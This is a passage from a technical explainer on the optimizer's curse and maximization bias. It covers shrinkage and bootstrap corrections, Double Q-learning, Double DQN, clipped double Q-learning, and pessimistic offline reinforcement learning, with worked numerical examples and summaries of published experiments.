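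The researchers then matched their simulation to data from Optimizely, a platform for website experiments, where they estimated that 82 percent of changes had no effect. Bayesian shrinkage had the smallest squared error when there were few treatments, but the bootstrap did better as the number rose towards ten. Picking the treatment with the highest raw estimate still led to the best choices. That result depends on each treatment having the same number of visitors, and so about the same noise. In the table of restaurants, where the noise differed, the restaurant with the highest rating was the wrong choice.

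### Corrections that need no prior

Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that his 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu offered two solutions, hierarchical Bayes and the parametric bootstrap. The paper dealt with decision trees of the kind described earlier. These suit a hierarchical model because every possible situation adds estimates for inferring the spread of true values.

The parametric bootstrap works without a prior. The agent treats its estimates as the true values, simulates new noisy estimates around them, and picks the highest each time. It measures how much it overestimates its choice in these simulations and subtracts that amount from its real forecast. The weakness is that estimates are more spread out than true values, so the best option is easier to pick out in the simulations than in reality. For two equally good options with noise of standard deviation 1, the agent should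 subtract 0.56 but subtracts only 0.40 on average. If the options' true values differ by 2, it subtracts 0.24 when it should subtract 0.21. Like any correction applied after choosing, this one doesn't change which option the agent picks.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, calculate the bias with a formula instead of simulating it. For example, suppose an agent picks a number to predict future observations and wants to minimize the squared error. Its best choice is the average of the n observations it has. If the observations have variance σ², its average squared error is σ²(1 − 1/n) on those observations but σ²(1 + 1/n) on new ones. The agent can remove the bias by adding 2σ²/n to the first figure, and it can estimate σ² from the data.

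The criterion extends this calculation to a wide class of decisions. It needs no prior, but the agent must know the cost function and how its decision depends on the data. In cross-validation, the usual alternative, the agent sets aside part of the data, makes the decision with the rest, and repeats this with different parts. The most thorough form requires one extra optimization per observation, while the criterion requires none.

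Iyengar and colleagues tried both on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, where the agent had to choose how cautious its investment rule should be. The raw average underestimated the cost, and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it. The criterion followed the true cost closely enough for the agent to find the best level of caution. A better forecast did lead to a better choice here, because the agent used the corrected forecasts to compare investment rules. The method relies on the decision changing smoothly with the data, as portfolio weights do. It is less suited to picking one of three restaurants, where a tiny change in a rating can switch the choice.

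### When the prior is a guess

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents the Bayesian correction as the answer to the problem. Some people who compare charities disagree. An analyst may have to estimate the benefit of treating light worm infections from a single study of much heavier ones, with no record of how such extrapolations turn out. Critics call inventing a prior in this situation a "wrong-way reduction", a tidy formula that replaces a hard problem with one that is no easier. To estimate how good the program is, the analyst now has to know how good such programs usually are and how wrong such estimates tend to be.

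The mathematics partly supports the critics. Empirical Bayes finds the prior variance by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the estimates, so it fails if the noise variance is also unknown. For example, the estimates might follow a bell curve with a variance of 2. If true values and noise contribute 1 each, the agent should keep half of every estimate, but if true values contribute only 0.2, it should keep a tenth. More estimates of the same kind would reveal the total variance more precisely, but not how much of it is noise. The proof that shrinkage removes disappointment can't show that the prior is right, because it averages over the agent's own prior. An agent with an invented prior will also expect no disappointment, whatever actually happens to it.

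One reply is that the analyst can't avoid having a prior. Taking estimates at face value amounts to assuming an infinite prior variance, which is rarely plausible. In the three-option example, this assumption gives a larger average error than assuming any finite variance. The same holds whenever the agent has the right prior mean and the noise variance is at least as large as the variance of the true values. Speculative estimates are probably often that noisy. But when estimates are good, a careless guess at the prior variance can increase the average error. If the true values have variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, an agent that doesn't shrink its estimates overestimates its choice by 0.38 on average, while one that keeps half of each estimate underestimates it by 0.57.

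The critics suggest trying several models and favouring options that look good under most of them, which protects against a mistake in any one model. Defenders of the Bayesian approach answer that the number of models an option looks good under is another noisy score, so the option with the highest score will again tend to be overrated. They add that looking at a question in several ways is good practice for any estimate, whether or not the agent is picking the highest-scoring option.

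The objection is much weaker if the agent can measure its own errors. When two analysts estimate the same options independently and equally well, half the average squared difference between their estimates is the noise variance. A record of past estimates and outcomes is better still, because the average rise in the outcome for each unit rise in the estimate gives the shrinkage factor directly, as in Senn's simulation. Many charities never learn their outcomes precisely enough for this, but a software agent that tests many changes, including changes to itself, could keep such a record.

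Repeated estimates can't reveal an error they all share. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) demonstrate this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They consider programs that use a statistical model to assign people to treatments, such as refugees to cities, and then use a model to predict how much the new assignments will improve outcomes. Analysts often split the data and fit a separate model for the second step, so that random errors in the first can't carry over. But if both models have the wrong form, they may overrate the same people's prospects in the same city. The program then sends those people there, and the second model also overestimates how much they will benefit.

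The researchers built a simulated refugee program in which no assignment could beat a random one. Standard methods, which rely on a model, still reported employment gains of around 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent in published work on real refugees. All but two of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* had relied on a model in this way. An A/B test that gives everyone in a group the same treatment avoids the problem, because the group's average outcome is an unbiased estimate. For individual assignments, Bastani and colleagues prefer data from a period of random assignment. They count only the people who were randomly sent where the program would have sent them, and give more weight to those whose placement was less likely. After they shared their criticism privately, one of the refugee research teams showed, without relying on a model, that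 its program did bring gains.

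## Double Q-learning: choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

An agent without a good prior can still forecast the value of its choice correctly on average if it chooses with one set of estimates and values the chosen option with a second, independent set. The option may have been chosen because its first estimate was too high by chance, but that error doesn't carry over to the second estimate. The cross-fitting that Berman and colleagues tested is one version of this. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, the same idea led to Double Q-learning, a modification of the Q-learning algorithm that Watkins introduced in 1989.

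### How Q-learning spreads an overestimate

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an entry for every action it can take in every situation, or state. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. Whenever it takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it updates the entry:

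Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state. The target is the reward plus γ times the highest entry for the new state, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards it. Suppose an entry is 2, the reward is 1, the highest entry for the new state is 4, γ is 0.95 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8, so the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.28.

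Researchers call this bootstrapping because the agent updates one estimate using another. It lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the final outcome. But the target contains the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. In reinforcement learning, this error is called maximization bias, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) treats that term as another name for the optimizer's curse.

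A textbook example shows how the error spreads to earlier states. From the starting state, the agent can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, which gives no reward and leads to a second state. Every action in the second state ends the episode with a reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1, so the agent should go right. Suppose there are ten such actions and the agent has tried each of them once. On average, the highest of the ten rewards is −0.1 + 1.54 = 1.44. Without discounting, the agent will move its value for going left towards 1.44 and start to go left. If some earlier state leads to the starting state, the agent will raise its value for that state too, even if nothing random happens on the way.

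The error shrinks slowly with more experience. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a similar problem, the bias shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of tries. With ten equally good actions, noise of standard deviation 1 and a hundred tries of each action, the estimated value of the step leading to them is still too high by at least 0.1, before discounting. In the textbook example, the bias changes the agent's choice because it raises the estimated value of going left and leaves the value of going right at 0.

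The error can grow when actions lead back to the same state. Suppose every value in a state is too high by x, and noise always lifts the highest entry a further b above the rest. Each update then stores a value that is too high by γ(x + b), so the error settles where x = γ(x + b), or x = γb / (1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.95, the values end up too high by 19 times b.

### The double estimator

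In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt traced these overestimates to using the same set of estimates both to find the best action and to value it. His alternative, the double estimator, splits the data at random into two parts and estimates every action's value separately from each part. The agent finds the action with the highest estimate in the first set and uses the second set's estimate as that action's value.

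As before, let μ₁, …, μₙ be the true values, V₁, …, Vₙ the first set of estimates and i\* the option with the highest of them. Let W₁, …, Wₙ be the second set. Van Hasselt's Lemma 1 states that if both sets are unbiased and independent of each other, then

E[W_i\*] = E[μ_i\*] ≤ max μ.

The second set played no part in the choice, so when the agent picks option j, the second estimate of j still averages its true value, μⱼ. Over many choices, the double estimate therefore averages to a mean of the true values, weighted by how often the agent picks each option. This weighted mean can't exceed the largest true value, and it is smaller whenever the agent has some chance of picking a worse option.

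Suppose one option is truly worth 1 and another 0, and every estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the better option 76 percent of the time, so its choice is truly worth 0.76 on average. The single estimate of the winner averages 1.20, while the double estimate averages 0.76. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps between the two options, always with the worse one at 0:

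| Value of the best option | Single estimate | Double estimate | True value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

The double estimate matches the chosen option's value in every row, so the agent is calibrated after choosing. But it underestimates the best option unless the two options are equally good. At a gap of 1, it misses the best option's value by 0.24, slightly more than the single estimate's 0.20. Van Hasselt's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that Mannor and colleagues proposed a similar split in 2007 and claimed that it removed the bias. The split removes the disappointment but leaves a downward bias about the best option.

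No other method can remove both errors in general. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, explains that for normal noise and many other kinds, no estimator of the best option's value is unbiased for all possible true values. This is because the best option's value has a kink where two options are equally good, while the average of a reasonable estimator changes smoothly. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved how large either error about the best option can get. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, neither can exceed 0.71 for two options or 2.12 for ten.

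An agent that plans ahead usually needs to know the value of the option it will choose. Suppose it can either take a sure reward of 1.1 or enter a state that offers the two options worth 1 and 0. If it values that state at 1.20, it will enter and get 0.76 on average. If it values the state at 0.76, it will take the sure reward. The argument for using the value of the best option instead is that the agent is still learning. With a sure reward of 0.9, an agent that expects 0.76 from the state is right to take the reward now, but it may then never gather the data that would let it earn 1.

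### The algorithm

Double Q-learning applies the double estimator to the target of every update. The agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and repeats these steps:

1. In state s, choose an action a using both tables. Van Hasselt averaged them, usually took the action with the highest average, and sometimes took a random one to explore.
2. Observe the reward r and the new state s′.
3. Pick one of the tables at random to update.
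4. If it is Q₁, find the action a\* with the highest entry for s′ in Q₁, and look up the entry for that action in Q₂. Then update Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [r + γ Q₂(s′, a\*) − Q₁(s, a)].
5. If it is Q₂, do the same with the tables swapped.
6. Continue from s′.

Suppose the new state has two actions, whose entries are 1.4 and 0.2 in Q₁, and 0.3 and 0.6 in Q₂. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.95, a Q-learning agent that had only Q₁ would use a target of 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.33. The Double Q-learning agent also picks the first action, but its target is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. It ignores the 0.6 because taking the highest entry in Q₂ would bring the bias back.

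Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the optimal values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent stores their values in a table.
- The discount factor is below 1, and the rewards have finite variance.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and updates both tables infinitely often.
- The learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n at the nth update qualifies.

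Van Hasselt's proof that double Q-learning converges treats each update as an ordinary Q-learning update plus a term that depends on the difference between the two tables. That difference shrinks to zero, leaving ordinary Q-learning, which was already known to converge. Both algorithms therefore reach the right values eventually, but the size of their errors differs along the way. The proof does not give a rate of convergence. *Finite-Time Analysis for Double Q-learning* (2020) gave the first one.

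### Why the calibration is only approximate

Lemma 1 requires independent estimates, but the two tables are not fully independent. The agent learns each table from different experiences, but it uses entries from one to update the other, so an overestimate in Q₁ can spread to Q₂. The values also keep changing during learning, so an entry may reflect choices the agent would no longer make.

Acting on the average of the tables creates a further mismatch between the double estimate and what the agent gets. In the example with options worth 1 and 0, suppose each table has noise of standard deviation 1. Their average has noise of 0.71, so the agent picks the better option 84 percent of the time and gets 0.84 on average. The double estimate still averages 0.76, which is too low, because it scores a choice made with one table.

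Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, found a setting where the lemma extends to long sequences of choices. They assume that every update adds new errors that never average out, as can happen when a neural network replaces the table, and that the errors in the two sets of values are independent. Under these assumptions, any values the updates settle on equal the reward the agent would actually receive by following its own error-prone choices.

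An agent can correctly estimate the value of its own behavior and still behave badly. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the agent can stay in a state for a reward of 1.1 per step, or take a reward of 1 and move to a second state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth 110 and the second state is worth 100. The errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The value of the first state can settle at 110, where the agent always stays, or at 101.2 or 100.2. At 100.2, the agent values staying at only 0.26 more than leaving, so the errors make it leave 38 percent of the time, and leaving so often keeps the value low. Ren and colleagues compare these two lower values to points where an optimizer stalls, and the agent may eventually escape them.

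Q-learning does worse in the same example. The higher of two such errors averages 1/3, and with a discount factor of 0.99 this adds 33 to the value of the second state. The estimated values settle at about 133 for both states, and the agent stays only 60 percent of the time. It earns about 100, which is about 33 less than estimated and about the same as a Double Q-learning agent earns at the lowest of its three points.

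### Roulette and a grid world

Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of $0. After each bet it returned to the table, with future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.95. The best plan after a bet is to walk away, so a bet is worth about −$0.05. After 100,000 trials of every action, Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner, without significantly underestimating them.

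The agent had enough data, since after 100,000 trials the average payout of even a single-number bet is typically accurate to about two cents. The error persists because a learning rate of 1/n makes each entry the average of all its past targets, including the early, inflated ones. If every bet's value is too high by x, the nth update removes only (1 − γ)x/n, so the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − γ)). With a discount factor γ of 0.95, halving the error takes about a million times as many trials. A learning rate of 1/n^0.8 gives recent targets more weight, and it reduced Q-learning's values to between $9.58 and $9.64.

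The second test was a small grid in which the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. Each step brought a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average of −1. At the goal, any action brought +5 and ended the episode. The best route took four steps and a final action, so it averaged +0.2 per action, and the starting state was worth about 0.36. Over 10,000 steps, Double Q-learning earned much higher rewards than Q-learning, but its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly any closer to 0.36 than Q-learning's.

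In the grid world, the method improved the agent's choices without making its forecasts much more accurate. Van Hasselt's thesis attributes this to the direction of the errors. A Q-learning agent that overvalues an action keeps taking it, whereas an agent that undervalues its favourite action soon tries something else. In the grid, the Q-learning agent often walked into a corner and kept bumping into the wall, which left it in the same state and reinforced the overestimate.

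The thesis also includes a task where Q-learning does better. One action leads to a state with two further actions, whose rewards average −1 and 1 and overlap widely. Q-learning overestimated the first action slightly, while Double Q-learning underestimated it by more. With only two actions to choose from, there is little maximization bias to remove, and the agent often mistakes the worse action for the better one. Van Hasselt found no task where Q-learning's advantage was as large as Double Q-learning's in roulette or the grid.

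Double Q-learning doesn't always remove the upward bias completely. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) repeats the textbook example with an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time, and so goes left at least 5 percent of the time. Even after its behaviour had settled, the Double Q-learning agent went left slightly more often than that. Döring and colleagues conclude that neither Q-learning nor Double Q-learning is best everywhere, so they mix the two and rely more on Double Q-learning for actions whose returns vary more.

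### Compared with shrinkage

The double estimator needs neither a prior nor an estimate of how noisy the values are. This is an advantage in reinforcement learning, where the values in the table change as the agent learns. Van Hasselt considered estimating the bias with a Bayesian method, as Smith and Winkler do, but doubted this would be reliable while the distributions keep changing.

The drawback is that each estimate uses only part of the data. An agent can split the data unevenly, but using more to choose leaves less for the forecast. Suppose the options are again worth 1 and 0, and all the data together would reduce the noise to 0.71. If the agent chooses with half of the data, it gets 0.76, and its forecast has noise of 1. If it chooses with nine tenths, it gets 0.83, but the noise in its forecast rises to 2.2. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample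 Testing* (2022) notes that swapping the roles of the parts and averaging the results makes the forecast steadier.

The double estimator also doesn't discount noisy options when it chooses. In the gold coins example, it would still pick the box labeled 60. A second, independent label for that box would average 45, so the forecast would be right, but the box with 50 coins would remain on the table. The earlier pair of actions with noise variances of 4 and 1, and true values with variance 1, shows the combined cost:

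| Method | Average forecast | Average true value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates from all the data | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Double estimator, half the data for each job | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Shrinkage with the right prior, all the data | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the agent acts on the average of its two sets of estimates, as Double Q-learning does, it again gets 0.30 and still forecasts 0.23. To reach 0.33, it has to choose based partly on how noisy each action's estimate is.

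## Double learning in deep networks

A table of values works for roulette but not for a video game, where the agent sees a new screen at almost every step. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a value estimate for every action. All states share the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so each update changes the estimates for many states. This lets the agent estimate values for screens it has never seen, but it also spreads errors from one state to others. Shared parameters and shared data also make it hard to get two estimates with independent errors, as the double estimator requires.

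The standard algorithm is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. The agent stores its recent experiences in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches of them. It computes its targets with a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that is refreshed every 10,000 steps. This keeps the targets steady between refreshes, but each target still includes the highest of several inexact estimates.

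An agent's value estimate for the action it chooses can be too high even if the data contain no noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) gave ten actions the same true value in each state. For each action, they fitted a smooth curve to the exact values at a few sampled states. The curves were wrong in different places, so the highest of the ten estimates was too high in almost every state. More flexible curves passed through every sample but were less accurate between samples, which made the overestimates larger.

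Shared parameters can also make an overestimate reinforce itself, according to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). Suppose the agent moves left and gets a reward. The update raises the estimated value of moving left on both that screen and the next one, because the two look much the same. If moving left now has the highest estimate on the next screen, that raised estimate enters the target for moving left on the first screen and pushes its estimate up again. In the Atari game *Alien*, the action with the highest estimate in the next state was very often the one the agent had just taken.

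### Double DQN

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proposed a minimal change to DQN, called Double DQN, which uses the target network as the second estimator. The agent finds the best action a\* for the new state with its main network, then looks up that action's value in the target network. Writing Q⁻ for the target network, the target is

r + γ Q⁻(s′, a\*), where a\* has the highest Q(s′, a).

DQN overestimated its values in all 49 Atari games tested. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, its scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the rewards it collected, and its median score rose from DQN's 93.5 percent to 114.7 percent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. But by the published scores, Double DQN did worse than DQN in 18 of the 49 games, and in *Centipede* it scored half as much.

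Double DQN still overestimates because its two networks make similar errors. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the two networks' errors for the same action have a correlation of ρ. The second network's estimate of the chosen action then repeats, on average, a fraction ρ of the first network's error, so a fraction ρ of the overestimate remains. With two equally good actions, errors of standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is too high by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.56 for a single network. The correlation is high because the target network is an earlier copy of the main network. Just after each refresh the two networks are identical, so the correlation is 1 and Double DQN is the same as DQN. Partly for this reason, van Hasselt and colleagues refreshed the copy a third as often in a tuned version.

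Later experiments confirm that Double DQN still overestimates. Nagarajan and colleagues found that it did so in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it never scored a point. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) reports that Double DQN reduced overestimates but did not remove them in a much simpler task, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill and the conditions change over time.

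### Deep Double Q-learning

Deep Double Q-learning, the algorithm that Nagarajan and colleagues introduced, trains two sets of values instead of borrowing an old copy. The network has two output layers, called heads, on top of shared hidden layers. Each head estimates the value of every action, and each has its own frozen copy. The agent trains them as follows:

1. It acts on the average of the two heads, with occasional random actions, and stores each experience in a single replay buffer.
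2. Every eight steps, it draws a separate batch of 32 experiences for each head.
3. For the first head's batch, it uses that head's frozen copy to choose the best next action and the second head's frozen copy to value it.
4. For the second head's batch, it swaps the roles.
5. It updates both heads at once.

To measure overestimation, the researchers paused training every 250,000 steps and let the agent play for 125,000 steps, with one action in a thousand chosen at random. For every action in a completed game, they took the value the agent had estimated and subtracted the discounted reward it went on to collect. They then averaged these differences. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in this average, and it doesn't show whether the agent overestimates some actions more than others.

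Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and did better in 47. Its overall score, an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, was 31 percent higher. The researchers then made the two sets of values more independent by sharing fewer layers:

| Layers the two sets of values share | Score compared with Double DQN | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
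| All hidden layers | +31% | Usually lower than Double DQN's |
| Only the layers that process the image | +32% | Lower still, often below zero |
| None (separate networks) | +23% | Lowest, often below zero |

Each increase in independence reduced overestimation, as the theory predicts, but did not steadily improve play. The effect varied widely between games. Going from shared layers to separate networks raised the score in *Demon Attack* from about 10,500 to 99,200, but the same change lowered the score in *Venture* from 1,160 to zero.

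Separate replay buffers had a similar effect. When both heads draw separate batches from one buffer, they still eventually train on the same experiences. In 11 games, the researchers therefore assigned each experience at random to one of two buffers, one for each head. Overestimation fell substantially and came close to zero in the version with shared layers, but that version played slightly worse. The version with separate networks played much worse.

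The researchers also tested whether Deep Double Q-learning did better only because it trains less often. Each of its heads gets half as many updates as Double DQN's network, which is updated every four steps. Doubling the rate for Deep Double Q-learning lowered its scores, but it still overestimated less than Double DQN. Halving the rate for Double DQN didn't help. The lower rate alone therefore doesn't explain the smaller overestimates or the better play.

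### Taking the lower of two estimates

A robot has to choose a force for each joint, so it can't compare every possible action. Actor-critic methods handle this by training a critic network to estimate the value of actions and an actor network to output actions that the critic rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that, under some basic assumptions, these methods also overestimate values, because the actor moves towards actions that the critic overrates.

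Using the target network as a second estimator, as in Double DQN, made little difference in actor-critic methods. The actor changes slowly, so the current and target critics were too similar to give independent estimates. Training two actors and two critics, with each actor's actions valued by the other actor's critic, worked better. Some overestimation remained because the critics learned from the same replay buffer and used each other's estimates in their targets.

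The researchers' solution was clipped double Q-learning, which takes the lower of the two critics' estimates. If one critic values the actor's next action a′ at 10 and the other at 7, the agent uses 7. Both critics learn from the same target,

r + γ min(Q₁⁻(s′, a′), Q₂⁻(s′, a′)).

This target is never higher than a single critic's, but it can be too low. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, each critic has independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the agent picks the action to which the first critic gives the higher estimate. The first critic's estimate of that action averages 0.56 and the second's averages 0, while the lower of the two averages −0.28. If that −0.28 error recurs at every step and the discount factor is 0.95, the values settle about 5.4 too low. If the critics' errors are identical, taking the lower estimate changes nothing and the overestimate of 0.56 remains.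 The method can therefore leave values too high or too low, depending on how closely the critics' errors agree.

Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimates far preferable to overestimates, because the actor avoids actions that look bad and so does not spread their errors. The lower of two estimates equals their average minus half the gap between them, so using it is a simple form of pessimism that penalizes actions on which the critics' estimates differ. The researchers combined this method with less frequent updates to the actor and smoothing of the targets, and called the result TD3. TD3 outperformed the best existing methods on all seven simulated robot tasks they tested.

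### Correcting some actions more than others

Clipped double Q-learning applies the same rule everywhere, whereas ADDQ, Döring and colleagues' mixture of Q-learning and Double Q-learning, adjusts the correction for each action. It builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the whole range of rewards that might follow an action as well as their average. The agent keeps two such estimates. When it updates an action, it compares the variance of that action's possible rewards with the average variance across all actions in the same state:

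| Variance relative to the average action | Weight on the estimate that chose the next action | Weight on the other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 1.25 | 25% | 75% |

Q-learning puts all the weight on the estimate that chose the action, and Double Q-learning puts it all on the other estimate. Suppose a state has two actions whose rewards have variances of 1 and 9. The average variance is 5, so the relative variances are 0.2 and 1.8. If the best next action is worth 2.0 by the estimate that chose it and 1.2 by the other, the agent uses 1.8 to update the lower-variance action and 1.4 to update the higher-variance one.

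The researchers compare actions within a state because they consider it harmless to overestimate every action by the same amount. However, the variance of rewards is an imperfect guide to the error. The researchers proved for a simple problem that, as the agent gathers more data, the variance it measures stays the same on average while the noise in its value estimates shrinks. An action with variable rewards that the agent has tried many times may therefore need less correction than one with steady rewards that it has hardly tried.

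Across ten Atari games, ADDQ scored higher overall than distributional versions of Q-learning and Double Q-learning, and unlike them it never failed completely. It also outperformed both on simulated robot tasks, but did far worse there than clipped double Q-learning. The researchers expected this gap because overestimation is more severe in those tasks and mixing two weaker corrections can't match a stronger one.

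### Whether less overestimation means better choices

Overestimation affects an agent's choices only if it is uneven. Suppose two actions are truly worth 5 and 4. An agent that values them at 15 and 14 still picks the better action, even though it overestimates its choice by 10. If it values them at 4.5 and 4.8 instead, it picks the worse action while overestimating it by only 0.8. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN played *Pong* optimally despite slightly overestimating its values.

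In practice, an agent rarely overestimates all its actions equally. In the roulette experiment, Q-learning overvalued every bet by almost the same amount, which hardly affected their ranking. But it valued walking away correctly, because that ended the episode, so every bet looked better than leaving. Any task that the agent can end early has this problem. The agent can also overestimate some states more than others, which misleads it when it decides which state to head for.

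DQN's scores fell as its estimates exploded, which suggests that overestimation does harm, but unstable training could have caused both. Changing the algorithm doesn't settle the question either, because most changes that reduce overestimation also affect how well the network learns. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) describes a new output layer that improved DQN's play across 57 Atari games, but its effect on overestimation remains unexplained. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude from their own results that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve performance.

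*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison, which tested 64 agent designs on 14 simulated robot tasks. Agents that overestimated more tended to perform worse, though the strength of the link varied greatly between tasks. General techniques were often the best remedy. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard average and spread, reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. Once an agent had general stabilizers like this, adding clipped double Q-learning or a similar correction often made it worse. However, layer normalization did very poorly on one of the two sets of tasks, so it is not a universal replacement for these corrections.

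Two studies of humanoid robots fit this pattern. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained critics without layer normalization and found that taking the lower of two critics' estimates generally worked better than averaging them. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used layer normalization when training a simulated robot to walk on rough ground, and found that averaging worked better. The setups also differed in other ways, so layer normalization may not explain the different results. One explanation consistent with both results is that taking the lower estimate helps when critics make large errors but is needlessly pessimistic when they don't.

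Needless pessimism can limit what an agent tries. Critics' estimates tend to differ most for actions the agent has rarely taken, so using the lower estimate steers the agent away from those actions, and it never gathers the data that would correct the estimates. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, found evidence of this when they shrank the actor, in some cases to 1 percent of its usual size. The smaller actors performed worse and varied their actions less, and their critics' value estimates were lower. Full-sized actors also performed worse when trained on data the small ones had collected, so the data was part of the problem. Replacing the lower estimate with the average, or even the higher of the two, often restored much of the lost performance. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, some small actors trained this way outperformed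 the full-sized actor trained with the lower estimate.

To correct for overestimation, the agent in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) estimates a range of possible rewards and discards the highest values before computing its target. Its performance fell substantially when it kept those values. But *panda-gym* (2021) found that removing clipped double Q-learning either made no difference or improved the results on simulated robot-arm tasks. Researchers therefore have to test whether a correction helps for each combination of task and network.

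An agent can also use different rules for forecasting and for choosing actions. In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) tried about 600 configurations of an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data, including versions that used the lowest, the average or the highest of several critics' estimates in their targets. The configuration they selected averages four critics' estimates to compute its targets but uses the lowest of the four to choose actions. It scored 74.8 on average across ten groups of simulated tasks, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. The agent differed from its rivals in many other ways, and when the researchers tested a lowest-estimate target, they also cut the number of critics from four to two, so they could not say how much the averaging contributed.

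## Pessimistic planning: penalizing uncertain options

If an agent playing a game overrates a move, it makes the move, earns less than it expected and lowers its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded data and cannot try an action to check its estimate, so an overestimate lasts until someone acts on it. For example, a hospital with old patient records, or a company with recordings of human drivers, may have no safe way to test an unusual choice.

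The most dangerous estimates are for actions missing from the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a Q-learning agent with a table never updates the entry for such an action, so the entry keeps its random starting value. If that value is high, the maximum in the update rule selects it. A neural network also produces a value for every missing action, and nothing in the data corrects it.

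Pessimistic planning deals with this by ranking options by

V − cσ,

where V is the estimate, σ is the standard deviation of its noise, and c sets the size of the penalty. If c is large enough that the true value very probably lies above V − cσ, statisticians call the score a lower confidence bound. An agent that can explore often adds the second term instead of subtracting it, because trying uncertain actions brings in useful data. With a fixed dataset, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, such optimism only makes the agent confidently choose actions with little evidence behind them.

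Suppose a hospital has records on eleven treatments. One has a true value of 0.5, and doctors gave it to 400 patients. The other ten have a true value of 0, and doctors gave each of them to a single patient. If results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.05 for the first treatment's average and 1 for each of the others. The highest of the ten single results averages 1.54, so an agent that trusts the raw averages picks one of the barely tested treatments 97 percent of the time. If the agent instead subtracts 3.3 standard errors from each average, the well-tested treatment scores about 0.33, and one of the others beats it less than once in 500 tries. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use an example of this kind to show how an agent can settle on a bad action merely because the data contain so few trials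 of it.

### A cautious score is not a forecast

Readings A and B from the discussion of shrinkage, whose noise has standard deviations of 2 and 1, show how the two corrections differ.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 3 | 2 |
| Score after a penalty of two standard deviations | −1 | 0 |
| Average true value, given the reading | 0.6 | 1.0 |

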